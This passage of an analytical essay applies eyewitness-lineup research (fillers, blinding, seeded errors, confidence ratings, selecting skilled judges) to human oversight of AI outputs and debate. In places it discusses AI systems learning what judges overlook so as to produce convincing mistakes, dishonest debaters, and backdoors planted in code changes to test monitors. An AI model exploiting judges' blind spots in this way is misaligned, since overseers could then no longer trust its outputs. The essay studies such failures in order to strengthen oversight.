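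Selecting correct answers in the same way makes the problem much easier to fix, because both kinds of answer then become more convincing by the same amount and a stricter judge can still separate them. If both the correct and wrong answers are the best of 100, a judge who raised the bar for high confidence from 2.0 to 3.5 would be right 98% of the time and would still accept 90% of the correct answers. If only the wrong answers are the best of 10, the judge would need a bar of about 3.7 to get back to 93% accuracy, and only 1% of correct answers would pass it.

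This assumes that the candidates are independent, that selection ranks them exactly as the judge would, and that the judge does not adjust for the selection. Selection is weaker than N suggests if many candidates are near-copies or if the reward only partly matches the judge's impression. With a correlation of .5 between the reward and that impression, selecting only the wrong answers lowers high-confidence accuracy to about 78% for N = 10 and 60% for N = 100. But a model that has learned what judges overlook might produce more convincing mistakes than any of 100 random attempts.

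The assumption that half of the answers are correct also matters, because selection can change that share. Suppose an AI drafts five correct and five wrong answers to the same question, and the developer keeps the most convincing of the ten. In this model, the answer they keep is correct 94% of the time. Selecting for approval helps when the AI can produce right answers and the judge has some ability to recognise them. It is harmful when all the candidates are wrong, which fits what Fluri and colleagues found when they restored the missing text.

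The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests how strong such selection might be. In their first story setting, people accepted 41% of wrong outputs before training. If each wrong output had instead been the more convincing of two, people would have accepted:

1 − (1 − .41)² ≈ 65%

Wen and colleagues observed this after training, and the same calculation comes close to their results in the other two settings. In the signal detection example, N = 2 lowers high-confidence accuracy only from 93% to 87%. The figures for N = 10 and N = 100 illustrate stronger selection and are not estimates for any real system. But Wen and colleagues trained small models, so their results don't put a limit on what heavier training could do.

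### Fillers with the same resemblance

Wixted and Wells recommend choosing lineup fillers in the same way as the suspect. If police found the suspect because he resembled a sketch or camera image, the fillers should resemble it too, not just fit the witness's verbal description. An innocent suspect will still look unusually like the offender, but so will the fillers.

Argueta and colleagues did not test this remedy. Their fillers were only the 21st to 25th closest matches in a 5,000-photograph gallery, so the innocent suspect, the best match from 24,000, had a clear advantage. If all six faces had been equally good matches and the same share of students had picked someone, about 10% would have picked the innocent suspect instead of 20%, and the other mistaken picks would have been fillers. But very similar fillers may also draw witnesses away from a guilty suspect.

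The closest counterpart in AI oversight would be a set of known mistakes that have gone through the same selection as the real ones. A developer could take questions with known answers, have the trained AI write many wrong answers to each, and show judges the one that scores highest on the training reward. Planting ordinary mistakes instead could lead the developer to badly underestimate the problem. In the example with N = 10, judges would confidently accept about 2% of ordinary mistakes but 21% of selected ones, a ninefold difference.

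However, police know that their fillers are innocent, whereas on the hardest questions perhaps nobody knows which AI answers are wrong. The developer would have to plant mistakes in answers to questions that experts have already settled, and assume that judges miss mistakes at a similar rate on questions that are still open.

Another remedy is to require evidence that played no part in the selection. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect found through face recognition unless other evidence points to that person. Such a rule might have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after a face-recognition search and a photo lineup. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, and the victim had not mentioned a pregnant attacker.

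For AI outputs, such evidence would have to come from a check that the model was not rewarded for passing during training. The reviewers' own tests in the programming experiment only partly met that standard, because they were new to the model but simple, like the tests it had learned to pass. The benchmark's fuller set, averaging 34 tests per problem, gave a much better indication of whether a program worked.

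### Whether an opponent can expose the flaw

Advocates of debate reply that a convincing mistake the judge would miss may be obvious to an opposing AI system that knows as much as the answer's author. The judge then has to assess only the disputed step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts that judging one crucial point might be enough to reveal a flawed output.

Debate also puts both sides under the same pressure to be convincing. In the signal detection example, a judge who compares one correct answer with one wrong answer and picks the more convincing one is right 86% of the time. If each side presents the best of ten arguments, and arguments follow the same distributions as answers, the judge is right 96% of the time. If only the dishonest side can choose from ten, the figure falls to 49%, no better than chance.

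The reply therefore depends on whether the honest side gains as much from selection as the dishonest side. Judges in the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues did well even though both sides presented the most persuasive of 16 drafts, which is encouraging. But those judges could rely on verified quotations, unlike the judges of the detective debates, who did hardly better than chance.

A dishonest debater may also have more arguments to choose from, because they don't have to be true. It can answer a sound objection with a false reply that looks just as good. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they may share a blind spot, so the honest one may never notice the flaw in the other's argument.

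Some conclusions are wrong even though no single piece of evidence for them is flawed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe. Each paper may be sound on its own, but if all ten rely on the same untested assumption, together they provide much less evidence than they seem to. An opponent can point out the shared assumption, but the judge still has to decide how much it weakens the evidence.

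Researchers could test the reply by varying which side can choose its best argument from many drafts. If judges become less accurate when both sides can choose from more drafts, selection helps the dishonest side more than the honest side.

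## Which lineup safeguards oversight could borrow

Some lineup safeguards help witnesses tell the guilty from the innocent, while others only make them less willing to accuse anyone. A developer borrowing a safeguard for people who judge AI outputs needs to know which kind it is. Nobody appears to have tested the lineup rules as a set on such judges, though a few studies have tested something close to one of them. For the other rules, the comparison with oversight is an inference.

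### Why a test needs known wrong answers

If every photograph in a lineup shows a suspect, the witness can't give an answer that the police know is wrong. Whoever she picks becomes the accused, even if she remembers nothing. If the lineup has one suspect and the rest are fillers, who are known to be innocent, a witness who guesses will usually pick a filler, as Wixted and Wells explain. In a fair lineup of six, that happens five times out of six. Fillers therefore protect an innocent suspect, and the police can tell how much guessing is going on from how often witnesses pick them.

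Much AI training resembles a lineup made only of suspects. A rater compares two or more answers from the same model, and the developer trains on the one the rater prefers. If none of the answers is known to be wrong, the developer can't tell from the rater's choice that the rater was guessing.

A developer could instead mix one unchecked AI answer with five answers known to be wrong. Suppose judges see 200 such sets and may pick one answer or none. They pick the AI answer 120 times, a known wrong answer 50 times and nothing 30 times. If the AI answer doesn't stand out, guesses should land on it about as often as on any one filler:

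guesses that landed on the AI answer ≈ 50 ÷ 5 = 10

The other 110 choices then reflect more than guessing. But if guessers were three times as likely to pick the AI answer as any one filler, perhaps because it was the best written, about 30 of the 120 would be guesses. The method also doesn't detect judges who find a wrong AI answer convincing, for the same reason that fillers are little help with an innocent suspect who looks unusually like the culprit.

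An experimenter can make a filler without knowing the right answer. For example, breaking one step of an AI's proof produces a faulty proof whether or not the original was sound. *Tampered ML* (2026) similarly plants flaws in experiments from published machine-learning papers. Reviewers see the original design beside the altered version and say which is sounder, or answer "Unclear". They then learn what the planted flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. The purpose is to check the flaws before using them to test AI models, but the same set-up could test human judges.

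The main drawback is reading time. A judge may need an hour to read five extra proofs, much longer than a witness needs to glance at five extra faces.

### Checking that the AI answer does not stand out

The Houston researchers tested the fairness of their lineups on "mock witnesses", people who try to pick out the suspect without having seen the crime. A common summary of mock witnesses' choices is the effective size, an estimate of how many lineup members are plausible:

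effective size = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If mock witnesses choose each of six faces equally often, the lineup's effective size is 6. If half of them choose one face and a tenth choose each of the others, the effective size is 3.3. In *The Effects of Alcohol Intoxication on Accuracy and the Confidence–Accuracy Relationship*, 37 mock witnesses checked several six-person lineups, whose effective sizes ranged from 4.24 to 5.35.

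A developer could show the six answers, without the question, to people who know nothing about the subject, and ask them to pick the one that nobody has tampered with. If they pick it much more often than one time in six, something such as its length or layout is giving it away.

This check can be too strict. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023) studied lineups in which software had altered the fillers' photographs, as German law requires to protect their identities, but not the suspect's. Mock witnesses chose the suspect too often. People who had watched the crime showed the same bias when the instructions discouraged them from rejecting the lineup and said that one photograph might stand out. With ordinary instructions they did not, probably because they were looking for a face they remembered. Judges of AI outputs might still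 learn to spot such a giveaway, because they would see many sets of answers, while a witness usually sees one lineup.

Charman, Wells and Joy (2011), in *The Dud Effect*, found that adding fillers who look nothing like the offender makes witnesses more confident in the person they pick. The extra confidence is unwarranted, because an implausible filler provides no evidence about whether that person is guilty. This suggests that a developer who pads a comparison with absurd answers may make judges surer of the remaining answer without giving them any reason to be.

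The evidence is mixed on whether fillers should be as similar to the suspect as possible. In *Lineup fairness*, witnesses became worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when the fillers were extremely similar to the suspect. But *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* predicted an advantage for less similar fillers and found that, if anything, the most similar ones did slightly better. Its low-similarity lineups may have been unfair, because witnesses picked the innocent suspect more often than chance would predict.

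For AI answers, it seems sensible to match fillers on features unrelated to correctness, such as length and tone, and let the substance differ. If the substance matches too, the judge has little basis for telling the answers apart.

### Seeded errors

Reviewers often check AI outputs one at a time, without fillers. In that case, seeded errors (known mistakes planted among the outputs) serve part of the fillers' purpose by showing how often the reviewer misses a mistake.

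Other industries already rely on test cases with known answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens and records how often screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't.

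Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want AI companies to do the same with the people who review AI agents' work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Apollo has planted failures in real transcripts to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They would also plant flawed proposals among the decisions that senior staff must approve, to see how many the staff overrule.

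*EduPanel* (2026) measured something similar with human experts, who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But they often noticed an error without changing their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. A seeded test should therefore record both whether reviewers notice an error and what they do about it.

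The false-alarm rate matters because most outputs may be sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers perform as well as those experts. They would catch 22 of the errors and object to 95 sound outputs. If the developer discards every output they object to, the error rate among the remaining outputs falls only from 5% to 3.2%. A test that planted errors but included no outputs known to be correct would not reveal the 95 false alarms.

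A catch rate can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 44% of seeded errors and find 22 real ones, the outputs probably contained about 50:

22 ÷ .44 = 50

This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 20% of the real ones, finding 22 means that there were about 110. The catch rate can depend on which errors are planted, at least when AI systems do the reviewing. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system tested caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI-generated research is likely to contain errors unlike those that people make, so errors that people invent may also be unrepresentative.

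Creating good seeded errors takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt failed, and the later one required deleting important sentences as well as inserting mistakes.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers, both sound and flawed, in medicine, mathematics and science, programming and Lojban. Experts marked or described the flaws in most of them. For one set of science questions, an AI model drafted 198 flawed solutions, and experts revised 165 of them, often to make the mistakes harder for a non-expert to find. In the medical set, the mistakes were the model's own. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and for 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two clinicians agreed with the official answer.

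These datasets also allow a stricter test, in which the reviewer has to say what is wrong with an answer. On the medical questions with reliable answers, a single clinician accepted 92% of the sound answers and rejected 44% of the flawed ones. In a separate comparison of 125 flawed answers, one clinician's description of the problem matched another's only 34% of the time. Some mismatches may reflect real differences of opinion, but a reviewer who rejects a flawed answer for a mistaken reason is partly lucky.

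Seeding can also change how reviewers behave. AISI worries that people who see almost entirely good outputs will struggle to stay attentive. Frequent seeds might keep them alert, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the seeds continue. Pistillo and colleagues point out that reviewers who suspect a test may also try harder than usual.

### Warning judges that no answer may be right

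The officer running a lineup should tell witnesses that the offender may not be in it, and that clearing an innocent person matters as much as finding a guilty one. Without this warning, witnesses may assume they should pick the best match. Menne and colleagues report that these instructions reduce picks based on guessing.

Their model of lineup decisions can show how the warning interacts with fillers. When the offender is absent, the witness notices this with probability dA. Otherwise, the witness picks the suspect because he stands out, with probability b, or failing that makes a guess, with probability g. Guesses fall equally on all N members of the lineup, so:

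chance of picking an innocent suspect = (1 − dA) × [b + (1 − b) × g ÷ N]

When the offender is present, the witness detects him with probability dP, and the same bracket applies if she doesn't:

chance of picking a guilty suspect = dP + (1 − dP) × [b + (1 − b) × g ÷ N]

The table uses invented values. Detection is 50% when the offender is present and 30% when he is absent. The warning lowers guessing from 60% to 40%, and b is 30% in the unfair lineup. The last two rows extend the formula to a single suspect by setting N to 1.

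| Test | Guilty suspect picked | Innocent suspect picked | Picked suspects who are guilty, if half of all suspects are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair lineup of six, no warning | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| Fair lineup of six, warning | 53% | 5% | 92% |
| Unfair lineup of six, no warning | 69% | 26% | 73% |
| One suspect, no warning | 80% | 42% | 66% |
| One suspect, warning | 70% | 28% | 71% |

In the fair lineup, the warning prevents few correct identifications, because most of the guesses it stops would have landed on fillers. With a single suspect, it prevents more false identifications but also lowers correct ones by ten points. A judge who accepts or rejects one AI answer is in a similar position to a witness shown a single suspect, so a warning would have a larger downside there than the lineup research implies.

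*FindTheFlaws* accidentally tested a much stronger warning. Recchia and colleagues selected the medical questions so that a GPT-4 model got 80% of them wrong. Clinicians answered each question themselves and evaluated the model's answer. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right only 20% of the time.

After the warning, the one clinician who answered every question agreed with the model less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the official answer more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). A pool of nine other clinicians gave the second opinion on each question, and their agreement with the model and with the official answer stayed at about 54%. The researchers didn't randomly assign the warning, so the first clinician may have improved through practice. Easier questions are a less likely explanation, because they should have helped the pool too.

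Judges who are warned that both sides may be wrong also need a way to say so. In an ordinary debate, the judge has to name a winner even if both sides are wrong. A developer could add "neither" as a third verdict and include some debates between two wrong answers, so that judges learn to take the option seriously. This would leave fewer usable verdicts, and the missing ones would probably come from the hardest questions.

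### Keeping the expected answer from influencing the judge

Witnesses tend to be more confident when they pick the face that the person running the lineup expects. *Lineup Administrators' Expectations* (Garrioch and Brimacombe, 2001) found that telling interviewers to give no feedback didn't prevent this. None of the study's 52 lineups included the thief, so every witness who gained confidence had picked the wrong person.

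Blinding removes that expectation, because the officer doesn't know which person is the suspect. It also produces better records. In *Administrator blindness affects the recording of eyewitness lineup outcomes*, officers who didn't know who the suspect was wrote down more confidence statements and more about how the witness decided. Officers who knew recorded witnesses' words in a way that made picks of the suspect sound more confident than picks of a filler.

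The value of blinding depends on the other safeguards. Greathouse and Bull Kovera (2009), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, tested 234 pairs of administrators and witnesses. Knowing who the suspect was had the most effect on how often witnesses picked the suspect when they saw all the photographs together after biased instructions. Unbiased instructions may therefore give some protection when blinding fails.

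Officers who don't know which lineup member is the suspect can still influence witnesses by reacting to their behaviour. In *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses’ Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021), 238 witnesses knew that the person running the lineup was blind in this way. Remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2" still changed their choices and their confidence. An AI assistant that tells a judge which answer they seem to favour could have the same effect, even if it doesn't know the right answer.

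Small police forces may not have a spare officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect. In that case, New Jersey's guidance to jurors, quoted in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, says that the officer should avoid seeing the photographs while the witness looks at them. *Eyewitness Identification* recommends having a computer run the lineup to reduce or eliminate contact between officer and witness.

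Software already delivers most oversight tasks, but several parties may still know the expected answer. The experimenter has the answer key. A manager may hope the judge approves a model for release. An assistant that summarises the evidence may have seen the main model's answer, and judges can often guess which side the main model favours. A debater can't be blind to its own side because it has to argue for it. The developer can still hide the main model's preference from the judge and the assistant, use neutral labels, and randomise the order. Randomising the order would also have separated the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story in the detective debates.

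Blinding does withhold useful information. If a model is right 75% of the time, its preference is evidence, and a judge who never learns it may reach worse verdicts. But the developer can combine the two afterwards. Suppose the model is right on 75% of two-choice questions, a blind judge is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the odds that they are right are:

(.75 ÷ .25) × (.70 ÷ .30) = 7 to 1

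That is a probability of 87.5%. If the judge had simply copied the model, their agreement would have added nothing to the original 75%.

### Recording confidence and decision time

The officer should write down the witness's confidence as soon as the witness decides, before any feedback can inflate it. In practice, officers sometimes fail to get a usable statement. *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* (Amendola, Mickes and colleagues, 2025), a National Policing Institute report, examined police records from Denver, Colorado, and Hartford, Connecticut. Some witnesses had answered the confidence question with a reason, such as "that was the hat he was wearing", and the officer had not asked again. Partly because confidence statements were missing or unusable, the study included only 153 showups instead of the planned total of about 350.

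Neither city had complete records of how long witnesses took. In a showup, it may be unclear when to start timing, since a witness may see the suspect from the police car and begin talking before the officer asks anything.

Oversight software can easily avoid these problems. It can require a numerical rating before it shows anything further, and it can record when each answer appeared and when the judge decided. Decision times are harder to interpret. Quick identifications tend to be accurate, but a judge who approves a long proof in ten seconds probably hasn't read it. AISI notes that people should ideally spend little time on either very easy or very hard choices, since extra thought helps with neither, so a fast verdict could mean that the judge knew the answer or that they gave up.

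### One answer or several

A showup resembles rating a single AI answer, while a lineup is more like comparing several. About 64% of US law-enforcement agencies use showups, according to a national survey also by Amendola and colleagues. Showups need no fillers, so officers can clear an innocent person within minutes of a crime.

Amendola and colleagues think that much of showups' bad reputation comes from how police conduct them. In experiments they review, Eisen and colleagues had the suspect stand beside two uniformed officers with his hands behind his back, as if handcuffed. Witnesses were highly confident in half of their false identifications, compared with 27% for witnesses who saw a live suspect in a laboratory. By inference, labeling an answer "verified by our best model" could have a similar effect on someone rating it.

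The laboratory half of the report is the experiment described earlier in which all 72 "definite" identifications were right. In it, 229 visitors to a science festival, aged 8 to 73, watched an actor from 12 feet away for ten seconds. About five minutes later, they saw either the same actor or a similar one in different clothes. Confident rejections were also more accurate than less confident ones. Of the 92 people who said this was "definitely" someone new, 85 were right, compared with 17 of the 27 who were less sure. Faster identifications were more accurate too. But five minutes is a short delay, and the participants knew their answers would have no legal consequences.

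The field half used the Denver and Hartford cases. A former prosecutor and a police detective rated the other evidence against each suspect from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), without knowing what the witness had decided. The researchers then compared the cases that had strong evidence with those that had weak evidence. The strong cases made up roughly 40% of hesitant identifications and up to 91% of more confident ones, although "definitely" was not significantly better than "probably". This supports a link between confidence and guilt, but strong evidence isn't proof of guilt. Police may also have looked harder for evidence after a confident identification, which would exaggerate the link.

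Lineups have usually produced better discrimination than showups in experiments with photographs. One explanation is that fillers draw some of the mistaken picks away from the innocent suspect. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues, 2017) simulated this and found the effect too small to account for the results. The model came closer when witnesses' standards for making an identification were allowed to vary, which hurt showups more. *Why are lineups better than showups?* (Colloff and Wixted) instead emphasises comparison, since seeing several similar faces helps a witness ignore the features they share and concentrate on those that differ.

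Both ideas suggest that judges benefit from comparing answers. Suppose a judge's standard drifts at random between answers, with a standard deviation of 1 on the earlier evidence scale, where d′ is 1.5. If the judge rates a right and a wrong answer on separate occasions, the right one gets the higher rating only 77% of the time, down from 86% without the drift. If the judge sees them together, the drift affects both equally and the figure stays at 86%. But the comparison shows only which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

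#### All together or one at a time

Reformers used to favour sequential lineups, which show the faces one at a time, because they stop witnesses from comparing everyone and picking the closest match. Hartford's instruction card, dated 2013, is still written for sequential lineups. Sequential lineups also scored better on the diagnosticity ratio, but that ratio can rise just because witnesses pick less often. Simultaneous lineups, which show all the faces at once, usually do better on ROC curves.

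Showing faces separately doesn't make the judgments independent. Colloff and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and others in which participants rated six faces one at a time. After identifying one face, participants were surer that a later filler was not the offender. A reviewer working through a queue of AI outputs might be similarly affected by the last one they approved. Shuffling the queue separately for each reviewer would at least stop the same outputs from benefiting every time.

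### Rating every answer instead of choosing one

Neil Brewer and his colleagues have proposed a lineup in which the witness rates how likely each person is to be the offender, rather than choosing one, and the police or a court interpret the pattern of ratings. This method yields a direct rating of the suspect even when the witness would have picked a filler or nobody in an ordinary lineup.

In a 2020 study, 1,669 adults and 273 children each rated 12 faces, one at a time. When the suspect received the highest rating and that rating was above 75%, the suspect was guilty about 80% to 90% of the time. Colloff and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that using the average filler rating as well as the suspect's rating raised the area under the ROC curve slightly, from .651 to .663.

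The same adjustment makes sense for AI answers. A judge who gives the AI answer 80% and the known wrong answers an average of 70% is probably just generous, and has separated them much less clearly than a judge who gives 60% and 10%. But the gain in the lineup data was small, and Colloff and colleagues want a direct comparison with ordinary lineups before any police force adopts the method. Rating faces separately might discourage the comparisons that help witnesses. Colloff and colleagues also expect trouble explaining to jurors that a suspect is probably guilty even when the witness gave a filler the highest rating.

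### Better judgment or more caution

A safeguard can make a judge accept fewer wrong answers without making the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier signal detection example, a warning that raised the judge's threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 would lower the acceptance rate from 16% to 7% for wrong answers, but also from 69% to 50% for right ones. If a safeguard instead raised d′ from 1.5 to 2.0 at the original threshold, the judge would accept 84% of right answers and still accept 16% of wrong ones.

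The New Jersey jury instruction is a cautionary example. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports that it made people doubt identifications in general without helping them tell strong ones from weak ones.

| Safeguard | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing similar answers side by side | Better discrimination | Measured for faces, inferred for AI answers |
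| Fair fillers | Fewer guesses and giveaways that favour one answer | Measured for faces, inferred for AI answers |
| Blinding | Less steering unrelated to the evidence | Measured for witnesses, inferred for judges |
| Warning and a "neither" option | Mostly more caution | Measured for witnesses, mixed for clinicians checking an AI |
| Seeded errors | None directly, but they reveal the miss rate | Measured once for experts checking an AI |
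| Immediate confidence rating | None directly, but it helps sort verdicts | Measured for both, with conflicting results for judges |

To find out which kind of safeguard it has, a developer could randomly assign judges to work with or without it on questions with known answers. Every judge would give each answer a confidence rating, so the developer could draw an ROC curve for each group. If the curves coincide, the safeguard has changed only how cautious the judges are.

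The developer may still want more caution. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a judge should accept an answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. But if judges are more accurate when they are more confident, the developer can get that caution without extra work by discarding the less confident verdicts. Having judges read five extra proofs, or experts spend weeks writing convincing mistakes, is worthwhile only if it helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones or reveals errors that the developer would otherwise miss.

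## Choosing and weighting skilled judges

Unlike a detective, an AI developer can test many people and keep the best. A developer can also keep everyone and give some verdicts more weight. Both plans work only if people differ in skill and the developer can measure the difference.

### Accurate, calibrated or confident

A judge is accurate if most of their verdicts are right, calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, and confident if they give high confidence ratings, whether or not those ratings are justified. Suppose Ana is right on 80% of questions and always says she is 95% sure, while Ben is right on 60% and always says he is 60% sure. Ben is perfectly calibrated, so a developer who selected for calibration alone would choose him. But Ana is the better choice, because her probabilities have a better Brier score (.18 against .24; lower is better). If the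 developer treats her "95%" as 80%, her score improves to .16.

Selecting judges for confidence would be no better. Victoria University of Wellington's *Navigating life's Hall of Faces* describes a test in which viewers of the television series *Game of Thrones* tried to tell its actors from strangers. Viewers ranged from very hesitant to extremely confident, but their confidence did not predict how well they did. The viewer who recognised the most actors, about 80% of them, also mistook about half of the strangers for actors.

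*Decision Strategies and the Confidence-Accuracy Relationship in Face Recognition* reanalysed data from 32 viewers on 168 test items and found that the answers people were surest of were remarkably accurate. Confidence in a particular answer was good evidence that the answer was right, even though a person's overall confidence was not good evidence of their accuracy. This suggests that a developer should compare a judge's confidence rating with the same judge's other ratings before comparing it with anyone else's.

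### Face-recognition ability and confident mistakes

The Cambridge Face Memory Test measures how well people recognise unfamiliar faces. People memorise six faces and then try to pick them out from similar ones in 72 increasingly difficult trials. Scores vary widely, and Dodson (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Eyewitnesses*, reports that they affect how well a witness's confidence indicates accuracy.

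His evidence comes from an experiment he published with Grabman, Dobolyi and Berelovich in 2019. People looked at photographs of faces, tried to find the same people in lineups, rated their confidence, and then took the Cambridge test. When they were 100% confident, people slightly above average on the test were right about 90% of the time, and people slightly below average only about 60%. The weakest recognisers were little more accurate when they were completely certain than when they had no confidence at all.

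High confidence from a weaker recogniser is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy. Grabman (2019), in *Investigating the Reliability of Those Who Provide (and Those Who Interpret)*, found the same pattern outside the laboratory: weaker recognisers made more high-confidence errors about *Game of Thrones* actors. Dodson adds that early results with a video of a mock robbery look similar.

Confident answers were also more accurate when people decided quickly. Completely confident picks were nearly 95% accurate when people made them within a few seconds, about 75% at around ten seconds, and close to 50% when they took longer. These figures are lower than the 97% from fair lineups partly because they count picks of innocent fillers as errors. The 2019 experiment also examined the reasons people gave for their choices, but Dodson recommends only ability and speed as guides to how much to trust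 a confident witness.

Weak recognisers may make confident mistakes because they are bad at sensing when a memory is faint. But even if they sensed this as well as anyone, they would make more confident mistakes than strong recognisers who used the same standard for saying "sure". In the earlier signal detection example, a judge with a d′ of 1.5 was right 93% of the time when highly confident, but a judge with a d′ of 0.5 and the same threshold would be right only 75% of the time.

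The second judge could fix this by demanding stronger evidence before claiming to be sure, as people who saw a face for only five seconds seem to have done. People can easily tell that they saw a face only briefly, but someone with a poor memory for faces may have little idea how well other people remember them. If the same is true of judges, a developer should not expect them to allow for their own weak subjects, and could instead use test results to set a separate confidence cut-off for each judge.

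A test also has to measure the right skill. *The importance of decision bias for predicting eyewitness lineup choices* (Baldassari, Kantner and Lindsay, 2019) reports two studies in which 402 participants saw pairs of faces, including some where both faces were new. People who tended to pick someone from these new pairs also tended to pick someone from a lineup without the offender (r = .43). Skill at picking the old face from a mixed pair was a weaker predictor of correct identifications (r = .22). This suggests that a test for people who judge AI output should include questions on which every answer is wrong, to identify those who will approve an answer anyway.

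### People with exceptional face memory

Police forces already select people this way. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) gave three online tests to 1,600 employees of the New South Wales Police Force in Australia to find super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good with faces. They invited the top scorers to the laboratory, where 38 took ten more tests.

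As a group, the 38 were about 20% more accurate than students on tests of face memory and face matching, but they varied a lot. On one hard task, comparing a photograph with a list of similar faces, the full group averaged 65%. The 11 who had scored far above average on each of the three screening tests, not just on the three combined, averaged 73% and differed less from one another. The stricter rule therefore produced a better and more uniform group, but only 15 of the 1,600 met it.

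Super-recognisers were accurate but not cautious. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave 20 difficult face comparisons to 37 super-recognisers and 16 forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally for police and courts. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, the examiners scored 91% and the super-recognisers 88%, which is not a significant difference. Novices scored 76%.

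Many of the super-recognisers' errors were very confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors. They called nearly 10% of comparisons inconclusive, which super-recognisers almost never did. They also took 8.7 hours on average to finish the test, compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers.

The examiners may be cautious more because they were trained in how to report conclusions than because they know their own accuracy better. Either way, a developer who picked judges by accuracy alone would miss the large difference in confident mistakes between the two groups. If someone will act on confident verdicts without checking them, the developer should also count each judge's confident mistakes.

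### Superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed looking for "superjudges", people unusually good at telling which side of an AI debate is right. They took the idea from Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study in which some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, and careful practice and working in teams improved their forecasts. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still helped one or two years later.

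If debate works only above some threshold of judge ability, as Irving and Askell suspected, a gain of a few points from using a similar group of judges could determine whether AI systems learn to tell the truth or to exploit the judge. For their proposal to work, developers need a way to tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without an answer key. Skill at judging one subject also has to carry over to others, including subjects where nobody knows the answers. It would help if training could improve judges who are not already good enough.

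### How much selection gains

Even with an answer key, a test partly rewards luck. Suppose candidates' true accuracy averages 65% and varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 points. Each answers 40 questions, and the developer keeps the top tenth. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of:

√(.65 × .35 ÷ 40) ≈ 7.5 points

Combined with the real differences, the standard deviation of the scores is:

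√(6² + 7.5²) ≈ 9.6 points

In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected judges score about 82%. But real differences in ability make up only 39% of the variance in scores (6² ÷ 9.6²), so the judges keep only 39% of their 17-point lead:

65 + .39 × 17 ≈ 72%

| Questions in the test | Top tenth's score on the test | Their true accuracy |
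|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 72% |
| 100 | 78% | 73% |
| 400 | 76% | 75% |

A longer test improves the choice of judges only slightly, because even a perfect test could not raise the selected judges' accuracy above about 75.5%. Its main benefit is a less inflated estimate of their accuracy. If all the candidates were equally able, the top tenth on a 40-question test would still score about 78%, and their lead over the other candidates would be entirely luck. A developer should therefore test the selected judges again on new questions and use only the second score to estimate their accuracy.

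The values of 65% and 6 points are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much judges of AI outputs vary. Dunn and colleagues cite one comparable result from face recognition, in which choosing the top 10 of 114 students raised accuracy by 8%. Superforecasters apparently did not show the fall back towards the average that this calculation predicts, possibly because practice and teamwork offset it.

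Simply adding judges could bring a similar gain. If three ordinary judges are each right 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right with probability:

.65³ + 3 × .65² × .35 ≈ 72%

That matches one judge selected with the 40-question test. The developer must collect 400 test verdicts (ten people answering 40 questions) to find each selected judge, while a panel of three needs two extra verdicts on every question. Selection therefore requires fewer verdicts in total after about 200 questions. Combining the two methods is more accurate than using either alone, since three selected judges who are each right 72% of the time would reach about 80% by majority vote.

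### Evidence for and against the proposal

Irving and Askell suggest finding good judges by comparing each candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. Comparison with other judges needs no answer key, but it understates differences in accuracy. Suppose the majority is right 80% of the time, and a judge's mistakes are independent of the majority's. A judge who is right 75% of the time will agree with the majority on 65% of questions, and one who is right 65% of the time will agree on 59%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a six-point difference in agreement. If the majority is right only half the time, the difference in agreement disappears, and if it is right less often than that, the worse judge agrees with the majority more often.

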